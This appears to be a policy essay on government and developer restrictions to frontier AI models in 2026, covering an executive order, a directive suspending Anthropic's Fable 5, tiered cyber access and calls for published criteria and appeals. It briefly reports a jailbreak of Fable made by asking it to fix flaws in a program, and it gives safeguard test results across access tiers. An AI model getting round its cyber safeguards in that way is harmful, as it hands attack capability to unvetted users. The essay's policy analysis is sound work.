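On 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Carahsoft's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* notes that the order forbids any new requirement for a licence or clearance before a company releases a model.

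The order instead invites developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the review can last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the NSA will administer the tests, which are classified. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the order doesn't define the "covered frontier models" it applies to.

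Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order, rather than a request, barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export control powers. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

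Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, essentially by asking it to read a program and fix the flaws. By Anthropic's account, this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but without the government's reasons nobody else could judge whether it had done so.

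If Anthropic was right, the directive kept very little from attackers. But it took Fable away from legitimate users and Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for.

Access returned in stages. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and that Fable 5 came back a few days later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the first group as "a set of US organizations", so Glasswing's foreign partners apparently had to wait longer.

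Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, offered it to only about 20 organisations, which it didn't name. The Next Web (2026) writes that the government approved each customer individually, but OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it sent the government customers' names and received feedback, because the review process in the executive order didn't exist yet. OpenAI released Sol to the public two weeks later, after the administration approved the release, according to Quartz (2026).

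### From lists of customers to lists of features

In September, OpenAI restricted particular abilities of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It planned to offer Astra to ordinary customers within days of the first release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic had divided Fable from Mythos in much the same way.

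Anthropic divided access into more detailed categories on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing into the three-tier Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how the company checked that the tiers behaved differently by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For a user with no approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

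By 1 December, approved security teams in American public bodies could also use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud service, including for work covered by arms export rules.

Restricting features affects most people much less than restricting the model. Novelists and accountants don't need Fable to write exploits, but they lost all access to it on 12 June. However, feature restrictions depend entirely on the classifiers, and the government acted in June because it doubted Fable's.

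### The charge of concentrated power

Critics of restricted access fear that a company choosing who may use a powerful model could favour its friends, and that a government could favour its own citizens or punish a company it dislikes. Kapoor and Narayanan object to licensing partly for this reason, since it would let officials decide which models the public may have.

Anthropic selected Glasswing's first partners. They included Amazon and Google, which are major investors in Anthropic and sell access to its models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview months before many competing security firms. This doesn't prove favouritism, because a project to secure the world's software could hardly leave out Google. But Anthropic's announcement described the partners it wanted only in broad terms, so a firm that was left out couldn't tell why. In October, Glasswing's members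 moved into the tier with the fewest restrictions and didn't need new approval for the models they already used.

OpenAI cooperated with the government in June but objected to its role. It said approval by officials shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. OpenAI loses sales whenever a release is late, but its point about defenders is fair. A water company that wasn't among the 20 had to wait for Sol, no matter how much it needed it.

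The directive of 12 June also raises civil liberties questions. As written, it would have let an American engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 while barring a Canadian colleague. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean collecting passports from people who only want help with an essay. A directive that doesn't explain the danger is also open to the complaint about unchecked discretion that two judges made in the Bernstein case.

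The government has a reasonable case too. A developer profits from releasing its model, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the safeguards are good enough. Officials may know from secret intelligence what attackers are planning, and they answer to voters, at least indirectly. They can also act within hours, while a new law might take a year. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to come from a law with a fair and open procedure. It said the June directive fell short of that.

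### Shevlane's reply

When Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022, he responded to the objection that it centralises control. He argued that publishing a model doesn't give the public control over it, because people can use the model themselves but have no say over how others use it, including whether a stranger uses the weights to make a virus.

This is true, but a controlled interface doesn't automatically give them a say either. On 12 June, Anthropic's customers lost the freedom to use Fable and had no part in the decision. People running open-weight models on their own machines could keep working, so the freedom Shevlane describes was valuable in June, though it may be limited.

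He also doubts that wide availability would make power more equal, because organisations with plenty of computers and skilled staff can do more with a published model than an individual can. Glasswing's results support him, since companies with their own engineers repaired flaws faster than volunteers did. But the restricted release also favoured powerful organisations, because it started with some of the world's richest companies. A host can correct this, as Anthropic partly did when it added water and power companies and offered patches through other products. A developer that publishes its weights can pay for help, but it can't give a hospital the model before criminals get it.

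Shevlane's best point is that hosting lets a society put decisions about access under public rules, which is impossible once everybody has a copy. In June 2026, the United States had hardly begun to write such rules. The executive order had set up a voluntary review of an undefined group of models, with secret tests. Officials used the control that hosting gave them to make the two most important decisions that month, the ban on foreigners and the list for Sol, without following any published procedure.

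### Rules for choosing

Publishing criteria is the easiest improvement. Anthropic now states who can apply to its three access tiers, for what work, and roughly how long an answer takes, which is much better than the selection in April. The government could similarly define which models it wants to review and what level of danger would justify a restriction. It could tell developers what the test is for while keeping the questions secret. Published criteria also help front companies write convincing applications, so someone still has to check the applicants.

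A right of appeal would let a rejected security firm complain to someone other than the company that rejected it. For a ban like the one on Fable, an ordinary court case would be far too slow. Officials should have to give the developer their reasons when they issue the order, if necessary to an employee with a security clearance. A judge or panel should be able to hear the dispute within days. Anthropic had received only spoken evidence when it switched off the models in June. A quick hearing could have tested the company's claim that other models had the same ability.

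A 30-day limit on restrictions would have changed neither the preview of Sol, which lasted 13 days, nor the return of Mythos 5 to the first organisations, which took 14. It would mainly prevent a temporary restriction from continuing because nobody gets round to lifting it. For that to work, access has to resume automatically unless the government shows why it shouldn't. The 90-day limit in the earlier draft of the executive order would have used up nearly all of the three months before a rival to Mythos Preview went on sale.

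An independent body, rather than the developer, could choose the early users. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run work like Glasswing. Six months later, Anthropic had brought the American government into decisions about the highest tier but still ran the programme itself. An outside body would have less reason to favour the developer's investors or large customers. But it might be slower, and the companies with the most expertise would probably want seats on it. It wouldn't have prevented the June ban unless the law had also required the Commerce Department to consult it.

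Access for allied countries needs separate attention because a fair American procedure could still exclude everyone else. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the directive, as written, barred AISI's British staff from the model. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* mentions a Reuters report that allied governments were discussing trusted access after the shutdown. Approving organisations rather than nationalities would be simpler, since Anthropic already vets each Glasswing member. A German power company's software may also be just as important as an American one's. An agreement would have to protect that company's access from being cut off by a sudden order, or the company would have good reason to rely on a weaker model that it can run itself.
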